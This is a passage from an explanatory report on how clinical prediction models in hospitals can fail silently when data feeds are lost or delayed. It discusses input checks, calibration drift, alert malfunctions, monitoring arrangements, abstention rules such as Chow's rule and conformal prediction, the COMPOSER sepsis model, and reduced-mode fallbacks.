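A check for unusual inputs can flag a very ill patient whose data are correct, because very ill people are unusual. It can also miss a stale value, or an average filled in for a missing one, because these make the patient look more ordinary. The check is good at finding combinations that should hardly ever occur, such as an adult's heart rate beside a newborn's weight, and may reveal a record that mixes two patients. It can't replace the checks on whether values are present and recent, and the software should run it before filling in any missing values.

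### Why accuracy figures come too late

A hospital could skip all these checks and just measure how often the model is right. That would catch any fault that matters, whatever its cause, but only after the outcomes are known.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months each. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during that time. The table compares their performance before deployment and from the seventh month onward. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks overstated and low risks understated.

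| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Delay before outcomes are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the wards | 0.82 to 0.78 | 1.01 to 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80 to 0.75 | 0.99 to 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84 to 0.82 | 1.02 to 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| 30-day risk, based on scans | 0.86 to 0.79 | 1.03 to 0.89 | 7–30 days |

Calibration worsened before AUROC did in most of these systems. During the sepsis model's first six months, for example, its AUROC fell only from 0.80 to 0.79, while its calibration slope dropped to 0.86. A team that tracked only AUROC would have thought the model was fine, even though its predicted risks were already inaccurate and the number of patients above the alert threshold was therefore wrong.

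Missing and late data tracked this decline much more closely than changes in the patients did. On a standardised scale, the association between missing inputs and the calibration slope ranged from −0.21 to −0.42 across the four systems. For patients' demographics it ranged from −0.03 to −0.06, and none of these associations differed significantly from zero. In the two acute-care systems, missing data increased most for recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and nurses' charting, which are also among the inputs an attack is likely to remove.

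This is good evidence for monitoring the inputs, but it comes from one organisation, and Kopanitsa studied gradual change rather than an outage. Each system also supplied at most two years of data, so it is hard to separate the effect of missing inputs from the effect of anything else that increased over the same period.

An attack would probably lengthen the delays in the table. The sepsis outcome came from clinicians' diagnoses, which do not reach the database while clinicians are writing on paper. Outcomes that do arrive can also be misleading. If a correct alert leads to early treatment that prevents deterioration, the alert looks like a false alarm in the record.

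### Alerts that stop without anyone noticing

Hospitals have used simpler, rule-based alerts for decades, and their failures show how long a missing alert can go unnoticed. At Brigham and Women's Hospital, one rule reminded doctors to check the thyroid function of patients who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for a year. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule.

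Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so the number of reminders fell slowly. Wright and colleagues discovered the fault in February 2013, when the reminder failed to appear while one of them was demonstrating the system. They estimate that it had failed to fire 9,774 times. They plotted the history of all 201 active alerts and found that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had been broken for 850 days because somebody had added conditions about sex and smoking to the rule, apparently by accident.

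Failures that produced too many alerts were discovered much sooner. After a software upgrade, the system recommended mammograms and cervical smears for a two-month-old boy, and users complained at once. Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' clinical software. Twenty-seven had experienced a malfunction, and 24 had learned of one from users. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but if hospitals detect faults mainly through complaints, the faults most likely to last are those that suppress alerts, such as the loss of a laboratory feed.

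Newer commercial systems have similar faults. *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) examined five years of data on 226 alerts at a hospital in Oregon and confirmed four malfunctions, none of which users or analysts had noticed. One affected a flu vaccination reminder that staff had to switch on by hand each autumn. In two seasons the analyst responsible was on leave, and nobody switched it on. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* reports that software releases and changes in workflow or policy still cause such malfunctions, and that similar patterns occur across organisations.

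### False alarms

People will soon ignore a monitor that raises too many alarms. Control Tower has 126 inputs, and its monitor marks an input in red if a statistical test finds a shift at the 5% level. Even if nothing has changed, about six inputs (5% of 126) will be red on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of no red inputs would be about 1 in 640.

A stricter test would produce fewer false alarms but detect real changes later. Faust and colleagues instead rank the inputs by their importance to the model, so staff can start with the shifts most likely to affect its predictions.

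The Oregon study gives a rough idea of how much work false alarms create. Kassakian and colleagues tested control charts, which flag a count that strays too far from its average or stays on one side of it for too long. The charts picked up 18 of the 19 suspicious patterns that an expert had seen in the same data, but they also flagged 44 alerts the expert considered normal. Only four of the 21 patterns on the expert's list were proven malfunctions. Eight had innocent explanations, and nine remained unexplained, partly because the changes behind them were years old.

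That last difficulty is a reason to monitor feeds in real time. A technician alerted ten minutes after a feed stops can call the laboratory to ask why, but one who finds a dip in a five-year-old chart may never learn the cause.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on who receives it. A technician can dismiss an alarm about a brief timeout in a minute, but a nurse who repeatedly sees warnings about data quality may start to ignore the model as well. A hospital could therefore send doubtful alarms to technicians first and warn clinicians only when a second check also points to a problem, for example when no data is arriving and several ordered results are overdue.

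### Who does the monitoring

Many hospitals have no settled way to detect unsound inputs. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 clinicians, computer scientists and other experts, and found that monitoring was mostly improvised. The chief medical informatics officer of one large academic centre recalled that about five years earlier nobody there had monitored anything, and that the hospital had started with yearly checks. Another interviewee had worked at an institution where the laboratory system produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

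Nearly all the interviewees knew that models deteriorate. Owens and colleagues blame incentives for the lack of action, since institutions fear being left behind in AI and may escape liability for harm they didn't know about. The interviewees came from personal contacts and referrals, so the study can't show how common these problems are. But people with a professional interest in AI at academic centres probably work in better-prepared hospitals.

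Monitoring can take little time once the software exists. At Mayo, four people took monthly turns to check Control Tower every Monday and Thursday, and each check usually took five to ten minutes. Building the platform took the team six months. The team also agreed in advance what to tell clinicians, using a four-colour code. Yellow meant that scores might be out of date and staff should use their discretion, while red meant that they should not use the tool, for instance because an input was missing.

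Under this schedule, a fault that began on a Thursday evening would go undiscovered until Monday. That delay may be tolerable for palliative care, but a sepsis model needs automatic alarms and somebody on call to answer them. During an attack, the people who understand the model may be busy rebuilding servers, so the hospital should decide beforehand who will take over the monitoring.

### When the monitor is on the failed network

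A monitor that runs on the same network as the model may fail along with it. At Stanford, the monitoring dashboard reads predictions logged in a cloud database that the hospital maintains, and patient data never leave the hospital's internal network. This protects privacy, but an attack that cut off the database would also stop the dashboard from updating. Staff might then see the last normal chart, or no alarm, and assume all was well.

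An outside monitor avoids that weakness but depends on a connection that hospitals under attack often cut. At MD Anderson, automatic alarms went to a team at the company that had helped develop the model. If the hospital cut its outside connections, the company would receive nothing, so its software should treat a lost connection as an alarm.

The same principle can protect a monitor inside the hospital. The monitor could send an "all clear" signal every few minutes to a separate device with its own mobile connection, and the device would sound an alarm if the signal stopped. Email is a poor way to deliver that alarm because it may also be down, as it was at Hillel Yaffe.

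An intruder on the network might also change the monitor's limits or its reference data, so the hospital should keep offline copies of both. The evidence on all these arrangements is indirect, because none of the deployed systems described here was under attack. A hospital could test its own arrangements during planned maintenance by disconnecting the monitor without warning and timing how long someone takes to notice.

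## When a model should withhold its prediction

The software can usually still calculate a score after an input check fails, so the hospital has to decide in advance whether staff should see it. Abstention means withholding a prediction because it is probably unreliable. Deferral means abstaining and also passing the case to a named person or procedure, such as the nurse in charge of the ward. If a sepsis model abstains without deferring, the score disappears from the screen and nobody is assigned to examine the patient instead.

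*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes two kinds of cases that can justify abstention, ambiguous and unfamiliar ones. A case is ambiguous if patients with similar inputs have had different outcomes, and unfamiliar if its inputs are unlike anything in the training data, for instance because a sensor has broken. When a laboratory feed is lost, a case may appear to be neither, because the values filled in for the missing results can make the patient look ordinary.

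### Accuracy and coverage

Coverage is the share of cases on which a model gives a prediction. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) defines selective risk as the error rate among those cases. Giving fewer predictions should lower the error rate, a relationship researchers call the risk–coverage trade-off.

Suppose a model is wrong about 10 patients in 100 and withholds its 20 least confident predictions. If six of the errors are among those 20, four remain in the other 80 and the error rate falls from 10% to 5%. If only one error is among them, nine remain and the rate rises to about 11%. Withholding 20 predictions at random would leave the rate at about 10%.

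*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how far real models fall short of an ideal model that withholds its wrong predictions first. In this example, the ideal model would make no errors after withholding 10 predictions. Rescaling the confidence scores without changing their order does not close the gap, because the model still withholds predictions for the same patients at any coverage.

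### One patient or the whole ward

*Certify or Refuse* (2026) assigns infinite risk to a model that never answers, so a model can't succeed just by avoiding errors. This is sensible when data feeds are working normally, but during an outage, withholding every prediction may be the safest choice available.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) contrasts methods that reject individual inputs with methods that can reject an entire set of new data. A hospital needs both. If the laboratory loses one patient's sample, the model should withhold its prediction for that patient. If the laboratory feed stops, every patient has the same problem, and 20 separate messages would only waste a nurse's time. Unless the hospital has a tested version of the model that works without laboratory results, it should switch the model off on every ward that depends on the feed and tell the staff once.

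The abstention rate can help staff decide how to respond. Suppose a model normally abstains on a fifth of patients, or about four on a 20-bed ward. If abstentions were independent, 12 or more simultaneous abstentions would occur by chance only about once in 10,000 checks. A count that high points to a shared fault, so staff should check the feeds before reviewing patients one by one.

### Chow's rule

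C. K. Chow worked out the standard rule for abstention in the 1950s, for machines that recognise printed characters. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a general form of the rule, in which a system should abstain when the expected loss from answering is at least as large as the loss from abstaining.

For a sepsis alert, let p be the patient's risk of sepsis. Suppose a missed case has a loss of 4, a false alarm 1 and a staff review 0.4. These values are invented, and the loss for a review must include both staff time and the harm from reviewers' mistakes.

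| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Send no alert | 4 × p |
| Send an alert | 1 × (1 − p) |
| Refer to staff | 0.4 |

Referring the patient has a lower expected loss than sending no alert if 4p is more than 0.4, which means a risk above 10%, and a lower expected loss than sending an alert if 1 − p is more than 0.4, which means a risk below 60%. The model should therefore refer patients with a risk between 10% and 60%, send an alert for those above 60% and stay silent for those below 10%. If staff could not review anyone, the model should send an alert whenever 1 − p is less than 4p, which means a risk above 20%, the alert threshold in the toy model.

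If the loss assigned to a review rises to 0.7 because staff are overstretched, the same calculation has the model withhold its prediction for estimates between 17.5% and 30%. At 0.8, both limits are 20%, so no range remains. The table applies the rule to the toy model's estimates for the invented patient.

| Review cost | Refer if the risk is | Old lactate carried forward (11.5%) | Average with missing-value indicator (7.6%) | True lactate (55%) |
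|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10% to 60% | Refer | No alert | Refer |
| 0.7 | 17.5% to 30% | No alert | No alert | Alert |
| 0.8 | Never | No alert | No alert | Alert |

With the old lactate, the rule refers the patient only if the loss assigned to a review is below 0.46. With the missing-value indicator, it makes no referral at any of the losses considered. The arithmetic is correct but uses a wrong risk estimate. At an estimated risk of 7.6%, the expected loss from sending no alert appears to be 0.30, but at the true risk of 55% it is 2.2.

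Chow's rule requires exact probabilities, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that nobody has these in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain large errors. Hendrickx and colleagues prefer to set the limits for withholding a prediction from a model's rates of true and false alarms on past patients. That can correct for ordinary miscalibration, but rates measured before an attack do not apply once a feed has failed.

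An outage also makes reviews more burdensome, because staff are busy with paper orders and telephone calls. Under Chow's rule, the model then refers fewer patients for review, just when its risk estimates are least reliable. One partial remedy is to let the burden assigned to a review differ between patients, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) does. That burden is small if a nurse is already at the bedside. The model would still not refer a patient whose estimated risk is close to zero, even if the estimate were wrong.

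### Input checks before confidence thresholds

The software should check the inputs before it applies any confidence threshold. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a separate filter that blocks unsuitable cases before they reach the model. A hospital could add such a filter to a vendor's model that it cannot change, and staff could see why a prediction was missing. The filter cannot learn from the model's mistakes, so a confidence threshold is still useful for the cases that pass.

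A missing input does not always justify abstention. The software can calculate the score with the lowest and highest plausible values and check whether both results fall on the same side of the alert threshold. For the invented patient, plausible lactates gave the scores of 9% to 55% found earlier. That range includes the 20% threshold, so the software should refer the patient, regardless of which lactate value it would otherwise have filled in.

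For a patient whose heart rate is 110 or below, the same lactate values give risks from 3% to 31%, a range that also includes the threshold. The toy model would therefore have to refer everyone who has no current lactate, and the hospital might as well switch it off. With a 30-input model, some patients' scores would probably stay on one side of the threshold whatever their lactate, and the model could still make predictions for them.

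Experiments on dataset shift support checking the inputs first. Rabanser and Papernot tested selective models on artificially corrupted photographs and on cancer-detection data from a different hospital system. As the shift grew, the models fell further short of the ideal because their confidence no longer separated easy cases from hard ones. They recommend combining abstention with better ranking of cases or a separate method of detecting shift. They did not test the loss of a whole clinical feed, which could do more damage.

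### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method of attaching a guaranteed error rate to a model's output. Instead of one answer, it produces a set of answers that it cannot rule out. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor*, used it to predict whether intensive-care patients with sepsis would die in hospital. It works in four steps:

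1. The developers train a model on one group of patients and set aside another group for calibration. Yang and colleagues used 13,397 patients for training and 3,349 for calibration.
2. For each calibration patient, the software calculates how badly the true outcome fits the model's prediction. A patient who died despite a predicted risk of 5% gets a high score for nonconformity, or strangeness.
3. For a new patient, the software tries out each possible outcome. It calculates a p-value, which is the share of calibration patients with that outcome whose scores are at least as strange.
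4. It keeps every outcome whose p-value is above a chosen limit, such as 0.05 for 95% confidence.

Requiring more confidence produces more referrals. In one example from the paper, the p-value is 0.37 for survival and 0.08 for death. At 95% confidence, the limit is 0.05 and the software keeps both outcomes, so a clinician has to review the patient. At 85%, the limit is 0.15 and only survival remains. At 60%, the limit is 0.40 and the software rules out both outcomes, which usually means the patient differs from those in the training data.

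The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the new patient and the calibration patients were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new patient's strangeness score is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has only about a 5% chance of being in the strangest 5%. The guarantee requires no other assumptions about the disease or the model. Conformal risk control, a newer method that limits other kinds of loss, also needs exchangeability, according to *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026).

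At 90% confidence, Yang and colleagues' model should be wrong for at most 10% of patients. It was wrong for 10.5% of 4,187 new patients from the same hospital and referred 29.4% for review. In a database from many other hospitals, it was wrong for 11.8% of 10,362 patients and referred 38.6%. The error rate was only slightly above 10% in unfamiliar hospitals, but the model referred many more patients.

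The 90% confidence level is easy to misread because the error rate counts referred patients in the total, although the model cannot be wrong about them. Among patients who received a single prediction, the model was wrong about 15% at the first hospital and 19% elsewhere. At the first hospital, it predicted death for 758 patients, of whom 397 (52%) died, so a doctor who took "90% confidence" to mean a 90% chance of death would greatly overestimate the risk.

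An outage violates exchangeability because the calibration patients had laboratory results and the new patients do not. Suppose a conformal sepsis model has 100 calibration patients with sepsis, and only four of them had a predicted risk of 11.5% or less. If the software carries forward the invented patient's old lactate, the model predicts a risk of 11.5%, which gives a p-value for sepsis of 0.04. The software therefore rules out sepsis at 95% confidence. The true risk of 55% would probably have kept sepsis in the prediction set.

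Yang and colleagues excluded patients with more than 30% of their data missing, so their results do not cover an outage that removes more than that. A hospital could calibrate a model on past patients' records after deleting the inputs lost in the outage. This would restore the guarantee only if the patients seen during the outage were otherwise similar to those past patients.

### COMPOSER

The best-known clinical model that withholds predictions is COMPOSER, which Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) described in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*. It uses 40 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and patient details, and tries to predict sepsis 4 to 48 hours before clinicians suspect it. The designers wanted to reduce false alarms caused by wrong or missing data and by unfamiliar patients.

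Each hour, the software weights every measurement by its age. The weight is 1 for a new value and falls towards zero at a rate the model has learned for each variable. Because the software centres each variable on its average, this gradually moves an ageing lactate result towards the average. The designers also tried to stop the model from learning how often staff order tests, a pattern that an outage would disrupt.

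COMPOSER then compresses the inputs into a short list of numbers and compares it with two reference sets, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. It calculates a p-value for each set. If both are 0.05 or less, the patient resembles neither group, and COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no score. If the patient fits at least one set, a neural network calculates the risk. Yang and colleagues' model, by contrast, mainly refers patients who could belong to either group.

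Shashikumar and colleagues developed and tested COMPOSER on 515,720 patients in six cohorts from UC San Diego Health and Emory University Hospital. The ranges below cover the three test cohorts from each setting.

| | Intensive care | Emergency departments |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.925–0.953 | 0.938–0.945 |
| Positive predictive value | 24–38% | 13–21% |
| Indeterminate hours, patients without sepsis | 24.6–27.8% | 13.6–16.1% |
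| Indeterminate hours, patients with sepsis | 12.4–13.9% | 6.5–9.9% |

The AUROC is not directly comparable with those of most other sepsis models, because the team counted alarms up to 48 hours before sepsis as correct and silenced the model for six hours after each alarm. In intensive care at Emory, COMPOSER reportedly produced 85% fewer false alarms than a simpler neural network with the same inputs. But the reported positive predictive values were 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the simpler network. Removing 85% of the false alarms while keeping the true ones would have raised 23% to about 67%, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

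COMPOSER's abstention results are encouraging for ordinary conditions. COMPOSER abstained about half as often in hours when patients were developing sepsis as in other hours. In a typical cohort, only about 1% of patients with sepsis had no score in any of the relevant hours. The designers chose the reference sets partly to achieve this, varying how much missing data to allow in the examples.

These figures come from hospitals in normal operation, so they don't show how COMPOSER would respond if it suddenly lost every laboratory result. It might abstain because so many values would be old, or it might accept the patients because ageing values drift towards the average. The team also had not adapted COMPOSER to general wards, where the invented patient is staying.

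Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low score. They suggest separating indeterminate cases with a lot of missing data from the others and attaching advice to each kind, such as ordering more tests. During a laboratory outage, ordering tests would help only if the results could reach the ward by another route. They also propose using weekly or monthly rates of indeterminate cases to decide when to update the model, but a hospital under attack would need to check them hourly.

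### The mortality study

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared deaths before and after two San Diego emergency departments introduced COMPOSER alerts for nurses. The study covered 5,065 patients with sepsis in the 705 days before the change and 1,152 in the 145 days after it. In the later period, 9.5% died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted would have died without the alerts. The difference is 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), or about 22 fewer deaths.

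Staff also gave the full set of recommended sepsis treatments and tests more often, in 53.4% of cases compared with an expected 48.4%. Nurses responded to over half of the alerts by saying they would notify a doctor immediately, and those patients received antibiotics sooner. These findings make it plausible that the alerts saved lives.

The evidence is fairly weak. The study didn't randomise patients and had no comparison hospital during the same months. Observed mortality fell by only 0.8 percentage points, from 10.3% before the change. The rest of the estimated benefit comes from the statistical model's prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen, after adjusting for season, the number of patients and other factors. That adjustment may be right, since the later period was mostly winter, but the result depends heavily on it.

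The fall in deaths was significant at only one of the two hospitals. Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems* that patients at the other hospital may have been too ill for earlier treatment to make a difference. They also warn that staff may have followed the alerts more closely because they knew researchers were watching. Five months is too short to tell whether the effect would last.

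Even if the alerts saved lives, the study does not show that abstention contributed, because it did not compare COMPOSER with a version that always gave a score. Nurses received an alert only when the score passed the threshold, so an indeterminate case presumably looked the same to them as a low-risk one. COMPOSER also ran on Amazon's cloud service, so a hospital that cut its internet connection during an attack would lose both the scores and the abstentions.

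### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

An extension of COMPOSER passes uncertain cases to a language model, Mixtral, instead of a person (*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025). If the score is above 0.75, COMPOSER sends an alert as usual. If it is between 0.5 and 0.75, Mixtral searches the patient's notes for signs of sepsis and 18 conditions that resemble it, and another program uses these signs to rank the conditions by likelihood. The system sends an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five and Mixtral has found a suspected bacterial infection.

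On past patients, this raised the positive predictive value from 22.6% to 52.9%, while sensitivity hardly changed (72.9% to 72.1%). The team then ran the system on 754 live emergency visits without showing staff the output, and the positive predictive value was 58.2%, compared with 25.1% for COMPOSER alone. However, an alert counted as correct if sepsis was among the top five conditions for a patient who had it, but as false only if sepsis was ranked first for a patient who did not. This uneven scoring probably makes the improvement look larger than it was.

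The extension is a poor safeguard against an outage, because it needs notes that clinicians may be writing on paper. It also helps only patients whose scores are in the uncertain range. If missing laboratory results pushed a patient's score below 0.5, the language model would not read their notes.

### When abstention makes a model worse

Withholding predictions can reduce performance even when every feed is working. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) tested models that identify 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from their health records and chest X-rays. The models withheld the predictions with the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty that peaks at a predicted risk of 50%.

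MedFuse, a model that combines patient records and X-rays, did worse when it abstained on some cases. Its AUROC was 0.739 when it answered every case and 0.705 when averaged over all levels of coverage (the share of cases it answered). Its area under the precision–recall curve fell from 0.449 to 0.396. Models that used only the records or only the X-rays also did worse when they abstained, as did two other combined models.

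Lechuga López and colleagues blame the poor results of abstention on class-dependent miscalibration, in which predicted risks look accurate overall but are far off for patients who have the condition. MedFuse's average calibration error was 2 percentage points for all patients together, but 49 points for patients with a given condition and 9 points for those without it. Abstention tended to give worse results for conditions with larger calibration errors among the patients who had them.

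Even a perfectly calibrated model would show part of that difference. If 7% of patients have a condition and the model cannot distinguish them from the rest, it should give everyone a risk of 7%. That is 93 points too low for the patients who have the condition and 7 points too high for the others. The records-only model's errors for one condition were nearly the same, at 91.6 and 6.9 points. So the problem may lie less in calibration than in using entropy to decide when to abstain.

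For a rare condition, few patients have a predicted risk above 50%, so the most uncertain predictions are usually also the highest. If three patients have risks of 2%, 8% and 45%, an entropy rule withholds the 45% prediction first, although that patient needs attention most. The common version of Chow's rule is also symmetrical around 50%, because it treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally harmful (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*). With the unequal weights used for the sepsis alert, the rule would refer patients with risks from 10% to 60% to staff, including the patient at 45%.

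Retraining MedFuse with more weight on rare conditions raised its average AUROC with abstention from 0.705 to 0.764, but the gains varied between conditions and were rarely statistically significant. Temperature scaling, a common way of recalibrating a model, left the AUROC at 0.705. This fits Rabanser and Papernot's finding that recalibration does little to change which predictions a model withholds. The MedFuse study used one intensive-care dataset and did not test the model at a different hospital or with a lost data feed.

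### The harm of silence

Withholding a prediction can also hurt patients, particularly if the model abstains most often for those who are very ill or unusual. A check for unfamiliar inputs could well cause this pattern. The distance check, for example, flagged the invented patient only when it was given the true lactate.

The evidence is mixed on which patients go without a prediction. COMPOSER abstained less often on patients who were developing sepsis. In Yang and colleagues' study, survivors whom the model referred had been sicker than other survivors. At the first hospital, their median intensive-care stay was 89 hours, compared with 55 for the others. But among patients who died, those the model referred had been less severely ill than those whose deaths it correctly predicted. It mostly referred patients of intermediate severity, for whom a second opinion is probably most useful.

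Withholding predictions would do more harm during an outage than these studies suggest. Normally, a patient with no score at 02:00 may well have one at 03:00, which is why so few of COMPOSER's patients with sepsis went entirely without a score. When a feed fails, the same patients can go without one for days.

Still, the value of withholding a prediction depends on what the model would otherwise have shown. For the invented patient, a risk of 7.6% produces no alert, so withholding it loses nothing and removes a false reassurance. Deferring to a clinician could help more, because a nurse told that no lactate result had arrived since 02:00 could phone the laboratory and learn that it was 4.0. The benefit depends largely on whether clinicians act on such messages, which only experiments can show.

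The objection to withholding predictions is much stronger for high scores. If a patient's vital signs push the score past the alert threshold even with a normal value in place of the missing lactate, the alert is probably worth checking, as long as the other inputs have passed their own checks. Withholding it would discard a useful warning. A hospital could therefore let the model send alerts but hide its low scores when lactate is missing.

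Staff may not have time to review every patient for whom the model withholds a prediction. At COMPOSER's usual rate of abstention in intensive care, a 20-bed unit would have about five such patients every hour, and during an outage it could have 20. Nurses could start with patients whose live vital signs are getting worse, then review those waiting for urgent test results.

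## Running in a reduced mode

An outage can last for weeks, and a model that withholds every prediction gives staff no help during that time. A hospital may prefer a reduced mode, a planned way of running with fewer inputs or functions. For example, a sepsis model that loses its laboratory feed could switch to a version that uses only vital signs.

### Graceful degradation

Engineers call this graceful degradation. A system degrades gracefully if it loses function in planned steps as its parts fail, like a car that limits its speed when a sensor breaks.

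Suppose the invented patient's laboratory feed stops. If the model keeps using the old lactate result and shows an ordinary score, it has failed silently. If it switches off and the screen shows staff that it is off, it has stopped safely. If a second connection delivers the same results, the model can continue at full function. It degrades gracefully only if it changes to a tested version that doesn't use lactate and staff can see the change.

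A clinical AI that has failed silently is easy to mistake for one running in a reduced mode, because both keep producing scores. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a prototype that sorts patients' messages in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language, by urgency. When the model's files lacked the tokenizer, which turns text into numbers, the software still loaded without an error. It could not read the messages, so its answers reflected only how common each level of urgency was, but they looked like normal probabilities. The prototype has not been used with patients, but a hospital that restores a model from an incomplete backup could have the same problem.

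### Conditions for a reduced mode

A hospital should choose its reduced mode before an attack and test it on exactly the inputs that will remain. It should also label the mode on screen, give it a separate alert threshold and limit how long it may run.

*Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) recommends that developers define fallbacks before a system reaches clinical evaluation, such as using physiological measurements alone when notes are unavailable. Fallbacks are harder to design during an attack, because the hospital may not be able to open the past records it needs to test them.

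The label should state what is missing and since when, for example "Vital signs only: no laboratory results since 02:00". Otherwise a nurse might compare the new score with last night's and think the patient had improved.

A time limit on reduced mode matters because conditions change during an outage. Nurses may chart less often, and ambulances may take some kinds of patients elsewhere, so tests on ordinary records become less reliable for judging how the system will perform. A time limit, such as 24 hours, would force someone to decide whether the mode is still safe.

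The toy model shows why the test must use the remaining inputs. Suppose that among patients with a fast heart rate, three-quarters have a lactate of 1.2 and a quarter have 4.0. Their risks are 11.5% and 55%, so the average risk for a patient with a fast heart rate is

0.75 × 11.5% + 0.25 × 55% ≈ 22%

A model fitted to heart rate alone would give all these patients a risk of 22%, which is above the 20% threshold, and send an alert. The full model, with their average lactate of 1.9 filled in, gives 18.5% and sends no alert. Both models use only each patient's heart rate, but the heart-rate model accounts for how much lactate varies.

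### Why the threshold has to change

Hospitals often set a threshold to catch a chosen share of cases, as the four health systems did when they aimed for 60% of sepsis cases. A model with less information gives scores closer to the average, so fewer patients reach a high threshold. A reduced model that keeps the 20% threshold may therefore miss the hospital's target, although in theory a perfectly calibrated one could keep it.

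*Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) measured a related effect in 78,475 emergency visits. Three hours after patients arrived, models estimated which of them the hospital would admit. About one visit in six had no laboratory results by then. Each method listed the 20% of patients with the highest priority, and the researchers counted how many of the admitted patients without results were on the list.

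| Method | Admitted patients without results on the list |
|---|---|
| Model built without laboratory results, used for everyone | 18.8% |
| Full model, used for everyone | 4.2% |
| Full model, trained with results hidden for 30% of tested patients | 8.4% |
| Older model without laboratory results for untested patients, full model for the rest | 13.9% |
| Full model, with a separate threshold for untested patients | 18.7% |

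The full model had learned that untested patients are usually less ill, so seriously ill untested patients dropped off the list. Switching untested patients to a model without laboratory results restored some of their places, and using a separate threshold restored the rest. The list still included 38.1% of all admitted patients, compared with 38.4% for the full model alone.

Most alerts use a fixed risk threshold instead of a list. With a fixed threshold, the full model caught 5.8% of admitted patients who had no results. A separate threshold raised this to 18.7%, and the same change at a second hospital raised it from 6.7% to 22.2%.

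The full model could miss far more people during a laboratory outage than on these ordinary days. Resetting the threshold would restore the number of alerts, but only testing the model on the remaining inputs can show whether the alerts go to the right patients. A single threshold can also affect groups unequally. With the separate threshold, the first hospital's list included 11.7% of admitted Black patients who had no laboratory results, compared with 14.2% when using the model built without laboratory data.

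The same study gives a rough estimate of how much performance a model loses without laboratory results. For predicting admission, the AUROC was 0.767 without them and 0.802 with them. For predicting intensive care or death, it was 0.868 without them and 0.885 with them. The differences at the second hospital were similar, at 0.037 and 0.015. These losses are modest for a model that developers built to work without laboratory results.

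### Separate models and routing

The simplest design has a separate model for each set of available feeds. A hospital with five feeds would need 31 models to cover every combination, but feeds that share a server or an interface fail together, so a few models may cover most outages.

*Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025) describes a small system of this kind. It combines models for different kinds of data and, if one kind is missing, uses the other model's calibrated prediction alone. When this happened, the area under the precision–recall curve fell by 0.09 to 0.11, while calibration stayed close to that of the single model. A clinician could still treat the predicted risk as roughly accurate, although the system separated high-risk from low-risk patients less well. The evaluation used past data from one hospital.

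A routing network is a single model with a separate path for each kind of data and each combination of kinds. If a source is missing, the software closes every path that uses it and gives the remaining paths more weight. Hooman, Larson and Wu (2026), in *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction*, built one with ten paths for intensive-care patients. They trained it on patients who had all three kinds of data, then removed some of the data without retraining the network.

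| Data available | AUROC for death |
|---|---|
| Vital signs, laboratory results and other measurements, notes, chest X-rays | 0.80 |
| Measurements and notes | 0.74 |
| Measurements and chest X-rays | 0.70 |
| Measurements only | 0.76 |

If this hospital lost its notes, the model would predict better if it also ignored the X-rays. The difference between 0.74 and 0.76 could be chance, but the drop to 0.70 is harder to attribute to chance. More data may not improve a network's predictions if it never trained on that combination of inputs, so developers have to test each combination.

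Averages can also hide a large drop in performance for one disease. Hooman and colleagues trained the network to identify 25 conditions as well, and scored it with F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1. Without notes, the F1 fell from 0.56 to 0.48 for sepsis and from 0.61 to 0.12 for acute disease of the brain's blood vessels, such as stroke, perhaps because the notes often named the diagnosis. A reduced mode could therefore be acceptable for sepsis but useless for stroke on the same ward.

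Another design, the mixture of experts, has specialised sub-networks and a component that chooses between them for each patient. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, these models lost the most AUROC in 16 of 18 comparisons in which whole inputs were missing.

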